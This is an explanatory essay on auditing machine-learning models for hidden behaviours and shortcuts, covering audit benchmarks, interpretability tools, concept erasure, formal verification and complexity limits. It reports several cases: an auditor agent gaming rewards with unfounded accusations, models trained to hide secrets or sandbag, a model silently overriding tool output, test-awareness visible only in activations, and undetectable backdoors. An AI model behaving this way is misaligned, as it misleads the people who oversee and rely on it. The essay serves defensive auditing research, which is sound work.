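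More skilful agents may waste less. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models with hidden behaviours. It then matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their tests, and its improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. In their first attempts, the agent learned to earn rewards by producing alarming findings or asserting conclusions it had not established. They had to include harmless models in the training to keep false accusations rare. AuditBench has no harmless models and allows ten guesses, so its success rates do not penalise false accusations.

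### Secrets, biases and altered neurons

Other experiments also had mixed results. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained three types of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One type concealed the user's gender, and researchers later tested activation oracles on it. The team gave the output of various black-box and white-box techniques to a language model, which had to guess the secret. Many techniques, including some white-box ones, did better than simple questioning, but writing the start of the model's reply for it worked best for at least two of the three types.

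Black-box testing was less successful in an audit that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran the same year. Some of their models deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and the auditors could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weaker. Further training was the most promising way to bring out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, and auditors who can only send prompts can't do it.

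In January 2026, Hannah Cyberey and colleagues described an audit for bias that uses steering vectors, patterns that an auditor adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept such as gender. If the steering changes a decision that should not depend on gender, the model is sensitive to gender. In simulated high-stakes decisions, they found substantial dependence on protected characteristics even where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs suggested little or none.

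This may mean the ordinary tests missed real bias. A name or pronoun in a prompt is only a weak signal of gender, and the steering can be much stronger. But if the steering is stronger than anything the model would meet in use, the result shows only that the model could depend on gender, not that it does. Nobody had implanted a bias of known size, so there was no right answer to check the two methods against. An auditor could look for real inputs that move the activations as far as the steering did and see whether they change the decision.

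If an earlier version of a model exists, auditors can also look at what training has changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after finetuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The models had several kinds of implanted behaviour, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. It could be especially useful for backdoors, because auditors who never guess the trigger would see nothing wrong in the outputs.

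Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal a shortcut that was already in the earlier one. The comparison may not always require access to the internals. Elias Kempf and colleagues reported in 2026 that a language model that compares the outputs of two versions can describe their differences about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Why the results point different ways

The results of these studies differ partly because they tested different kinds of hidden behaviour. If a behaviour appears in ordinary replies, an auditor can find it by talking to the model. In AuditBench, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. Internal tools help more when the behaviour needs an unusual trigger, or when the auditor already knows the behaviour and wants to find its cause.

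How useful a tool looks also depends on what it is compared with. On the model that was sceptical of regulation, activation oracles look impressive compared with plain chat but unnecessary compared with generated prompts. AuditBench did not include natural-language autoencoders, so it is unclear whether they would help an agent that already had the benchmark's best black-box tools.

Auditors can use tests to find a fault and internal tools to explain it. Automated tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored the results of tools it had called. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a program to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before running the program and then relied on its own result. A second internal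 method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this explanation. The tests alone could not rule out others, such as the model misreading the program's output.

Internal tools can also help auditors judge whether to believe a good test result. Anthropic reports that in a coding test where Claude had the chance to take destructive actions, its activations showed signs 16% of the time that it recognised the situation as a test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. An auditor who could see only Claude's replies would have had no sign of this difference. Nobody can check these percentages against what the model actually represents, so they are more useful for comparing tests than as exact rates.

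This use may become more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the most successful black-box tools in AuditBench don't depend on written reasoning, so this trend does not necessarily weaken them.

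### Do implanted behaviours resemble accidental shortcuts?

All these success rates come from tests on faults that researchers implanted. Such faults usually come from a short burst of extra training on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces, whereas an accidental shortcut develops during ordinary training, together with everything else the model learns.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after finetuning on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when measured on only the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. Adding these differences to a model's activations made it produce text resembling its finetuning data. Mixing unrelated conversations into that data weakened the traces. This may partly explain why internal tools did not help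 on AuditBench's conversation-trained models, whose data was half ordinary conversations.

If implanted behaviours are easier to see in the activations than accidental ones, blind audits should exaggerate the value of internal tools. Those tools still did worse than generated prompts, which strengthens the case for black-box testing. But some black-box tools also had an unrealistic advantage, because models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to write similar text. It is hard to say which advantage is larger.

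In other ways the implanted behaviours are harder to find. Researchers trained these models to deny them, whereas an X-ray classifier that relies on a metal tag isn't trained to hide it. Auditors who do badly on a model trained to hide its behaviour might do much better on one with an ordinary shortcut.

The main argument for using implanted behaviours is that someone knows what the auditor should find. When an auditor reports a shortcut in a commercial model, nobody can say how many others the auditor missed. Implanted behaviours also need not be completely artificial. In the four-team audit, nobody trained the chatbot to exploit the last five errors, but it learned to do so from its other training.

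A closer imitation would change only the data and let the model learn the shortcut from it. Researchers did this with Waterbirds, the tagged hand X-rays and the biographies of professors and nurses. They could do the same with a language model, for example by building a large and varied training set in which the right answers usually have a certain writing style. They would then check that the model relied on the style before giving it to auditors. This would take more training than a short finetuning run, because the false correlation would have to be present throughout, but the fault would be much more like the ones auditors meet in practice.

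### The access auditors get

Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguished black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can only query a system must search for problems by trial and error. They cannot study its parts separately, so they may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Auditors who also have the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and so find harmful inputs far more efficiently. If they can also train the model, they can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed but did not remove.

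AuditBench shows that more access can make an audit worse, at least when an agent with limited time spends it on a misleading tool. This is a reason to improve tools and auditors' skills rather than to withhold access, since an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test. The four-team audit also supports Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access, because the training data seems to have mattered more in that audit than the weights.

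Even the best black-box tools require more access than ordinary customers get. With these tools, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, has the model produce the user's messages, or removes the chat formatting. Many commercial services allow none of this. A developer could offer auditors all three without sharing the model's weights, which would avoid the worry about leaks.

Regulators in the European Union can now demand considerably more. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when its documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or when it needs to investigate serious EU-wide risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, and it can ask for the source code and weights. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global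 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers, so a university group or hospital that wants to check a model can't use them. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes the data only in broad terms and would be little help in finding a shortcut. An auditor in the four-team exercise would have needed the documents themselves.

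In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would go beyond the present voluntary audits and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Depending on the final terms, they could follow a model through training and ask for the data behind a suspicious reply, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

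## Can an audit show that no shortcut is present?

A blind audit measures how often auditors find a fault that somebody put there. A hospital that is about to buy an X-ray classifier would rather hear that it has no shortcut, which is much harder to establish. One pair of X-rays can prove that a classifier relies on a metal tag, if the images differ only in the tag and the diagnoses differ. To prove that it doesn't, an auditor has to know that no such pair exists:

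- The tag matters if f(x with tag) ≠ f(x without tag) for **some** X-ray x.
- The tag doesn't matter if f(x with tag) = f(x without tag) for **every** X-ray x.

An auditor can't test a model on every possible X-ray. Even an image of 28 × 28 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible forms. To rule out every shortcut, not just the tag, the auditor would also need a complete list of the features the model shouldn't use, which nobody can write for a complicated task. Auditors can still support narrower claims about a named feature, a range of inputs or a maximum failure rate.

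### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of the X-rays from some source. The chance that n randomly chosen X-rays from that source all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A hospital system that takes a million X-rays a year could still see up to 300 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

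Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Cook (2010) points out in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that the bound shrinks as clean cases accumulate but never reaches zero. The bound is also a ceiling, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommend using what is already known about the risk. An auditor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.01% after 10,000 clean tests. Another common neutral starting point gives 0.005%.

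The bound applies only to X-rays from the same source. Suppose one in 100,000 X-rays from that source has a tag. A random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no tags, so a classifier that treats every tag as a sign of pneumonia could easily pass. At a hospital that tags every image, the same classifier would diagnose pneumonia in every healthy patient.

Paired-input tests make better use of the same effort. If the auditor pastes a tag into 10,000 random X-rays and no diagnosis changes, the tag probably changes fewer than 0.03% of diagnoses for X-rays of that kind. This tests the shortcut directly, but it covers only that tag in that position, not scanner grain. If the model fails and the developer repairs it, the auditor needs a fresh sample, because the repair may work only on the images that failed the test.

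### Withholding the feature

A developer can give a stronger guarantee by removing the feature from every input. If the developer crops the corners off every X-ray, two images that differ only in a corner tag become identical, so the classifier must give them the same output. This holds for a model of any size, and no testing is necessary.

Proxies may remain, though. For example, the name of an all-women college indicated gender in the applications that Amazon's hiring tool scored. Zech's network recognised the hospital from many regions of the image besides the markers, so cropping out the markers would probably not have been enough to hide the hospital. Weak clues can also identify the hospital more reliably together than alone. If an image contains 25 independent clues, each pointing to the right hospital 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time.

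An auditor can check for proxies by training a separate network to predict which hospital each cropped image came from. If it succeeds, the images contain proxies for the hospital, though the classifier may not use them. Failure doesn't rule proxies out, because a better network might still succeed.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Auditors cannot crop a patient's sex out of an X-ray, but they can use concept erasure, which changes the activations inside the network. The best-known method, *LEACE* (2023), is a formula that removes all covariance between the activations and a labelled concept. If the concept is "has a tag", for example, X-rays with and without a tag end up with the same average activations. A linear predictor, such as a linear probe, then cannot predict the concept with a lower average error than it would get by giving every X-ray the same probability. The formula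 needs little more than averages and covariances, so it is practical for large networks too.

However, the rest of the network is not a linear reader. Suppose that after the treatment a neuron's activation a is always 4 without a tag, and either 3 or 5, equally often, with one. Both groups average 4. But the next layer needs only two neurons to compute

max(0, a − 4) + max(0, 4 − a)

which is 1 with a tag and 0 without.

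*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) contrasts this guarantee with what a reader can recover within each class of the task. For example, a neuron might output +1 for sick patients with a tag and healthy patients without one, and −1 for everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the tagged and untagged averages are both zero, yet among sick patients the neuron identifies the tag perfectly. The study also points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. If tagged X-rays score 0, 0 and 3 and untagged ones all score 1, the averages match, but a tagged X-ray has the lower score two times out of three.

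Erasure can also remove too much, because a shortcut feature is correlated with the right answer. If patients with tagged X-rays are sicker, a neuron that responds only to diseased lungs will have a higher average activation on those X-rays, and LEACE will remove that difference as information about the tag. A later method, SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the diagnosis. Other methods aim to make the activations fully independent of the concept, which would also prevent nonlinear probes from detecting it. But if the tag and the disease are correlated in the data, activations that reveal nothing about the tag can't fully reveal the disease either. A developer could avoid this by fitting the eraser to X-rays on which tags appear at random, but anyone who has such images could train the classifier on them instead.

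### Proving that an output cannot change

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The auditor gives a program the network, a range of allowed inputs and a forbidden output. The program proves that no input in the range produces that output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. To check for tags, the auditor could let every pixel in the corner take any brightness, hold the rest of the X-ray fixed and forbid a change of diagnosis. A proof would cover every possible tag in that corner, but each X-ray would need its own proof.

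A tiny example shows how verifiers work. Let t be the darkness of the tag, anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose the network computes

output = max(0, 2 + t) − max(0, 1 + t)

and diagnoses pneumonia above 1.6. The output is always 1, but the verifier doesn't know that. It works out that the first term lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. That doesn't rule out pneumonia. The verifier therefore splits the range at t = 0.5 and repeats the calculation. In each half the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which completes the proof. Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds and choose their splits more cleverly, but each further round of splitting can double the number of cases.

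*Reluplex* (2017) verified the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had about 300 neurons, ten times more than earlier tools could manage. Verifiers now compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports modern designs, including the transformers on which language models are based, but this does not mean it can prove much about a large model that uses them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verifying neural networks an open problem.

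Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the decision threshold can depend on the software that runs the network.

Verification can also support claims about a network's parts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits that reproduce a small image network's output. They attached a copy of the circuit to the full network, fed both the same input, and used α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other across a whole range around the chosen images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the usual method of checking sample images took 0.23 seconds per circuit, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed within the tolerance across the range. All the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger (about 19 parts against 16), but each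 took about 50 minutes. On images from an aircraft taxiing task, just 9.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance.

These ranges consist of small changes to given images. A pasted tag is a large change, so an auditor would have to specify a different range, which is the hardest part for many shortcuts. "Any brightness in this corner" is easy to write as a range of numbers, but "the same patient on another manufacturer's scanner" and "the same question from a different kind of user" are not.

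### Why no fast general method is likely

Computer scientists have studied whether better software could remove these limits. A problem belongs to the class P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It belongs to NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

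Guy Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that finding an input that breaks a given rule is NP-complete for networks like the small formula at the start. The problem is this hard because neurons can act as logic gates. When x and y are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Anyone can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 only for a correct solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

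Explanations of single predictions face the same problem. A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the prediction whatever values the other features take. If the tag alone is a sufficient reason for "pneumonia", the classifier has a shortcut. If the lung is, no tag could have changed that diagnosis. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for different models:

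| Question about one prediction | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Solving a coNP-complete problem amounts to showing that an NP-complete one has no solution. The last entry, Σ₂ᵖ, is probably harder still, because each candidate set needs a second search to confirm that nothing overturns it. The table gives some formal support for preferring readable models, although one question is hard even for decision trees.

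Even if an auditor accepts a little uncertainty, the smallest set of features that settles a prediction can be hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) considered sets that settle a prediction with, say, 99% probability. An auditor can estimate that probability for one set by giving the other features random values. But an image of 10,000 pixels has more than 10³³ sets of ten pixels, too many to test one by one, and they proved that no fast method can always get reasonably close to the smallest size unless P equals NP.

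Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) obtained similar results for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's output is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. This difference in difficulty may partly explain why some circuits look faithful on test examples but fail on other inputs.

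Adolfi and colleagues also found useful questions that are easier to answer. An auditor who suspects that some of 20 neurons carry the tag's signal can check whether switching off any combination of them changes the diagnosis for one X-ray. Testing every combination takes about a million runs, which is feasible for a small network, and would catch a shortcut that the network computes twice.

### What the hardness results rest on

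Each result that no fast general method exists assumes that P differs from NP, which is still an open question, or makes a related assumption. None of the main results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in October 2026 that this hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Arguments that used the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time therefore no longer hold.

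Adolfi and colleagues also found that circuits stay hard to find in shallow networks, but this result depends on a further conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that conjecture, so the hypothesis's refutation removes one reason to believe the conjecture but doesn't disprove it.

Verifiers won't become faster as a result, at least for now. According to Aaronson (2026), the new method's running time for n variables grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is only slightly slower than exponential growth. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

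Worst-case hardness means that no method can be both fast and correct on every network, but the classifier an auditor is examining may not be a hard case. Programs often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for some circuit questions. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes them easier to analyse than a network built from a logic puzzle, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Even with unlimited computing power, attribution scores would still be subject to the impossibility theorem, and one network could still have many explanations.

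Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than accidental shortcuts. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a flaw that no efficient test will detect. Accidental shortcuts are not designed to escape notice, and they usually rely on features that are common in the training data, where an auditor with access can look for them.
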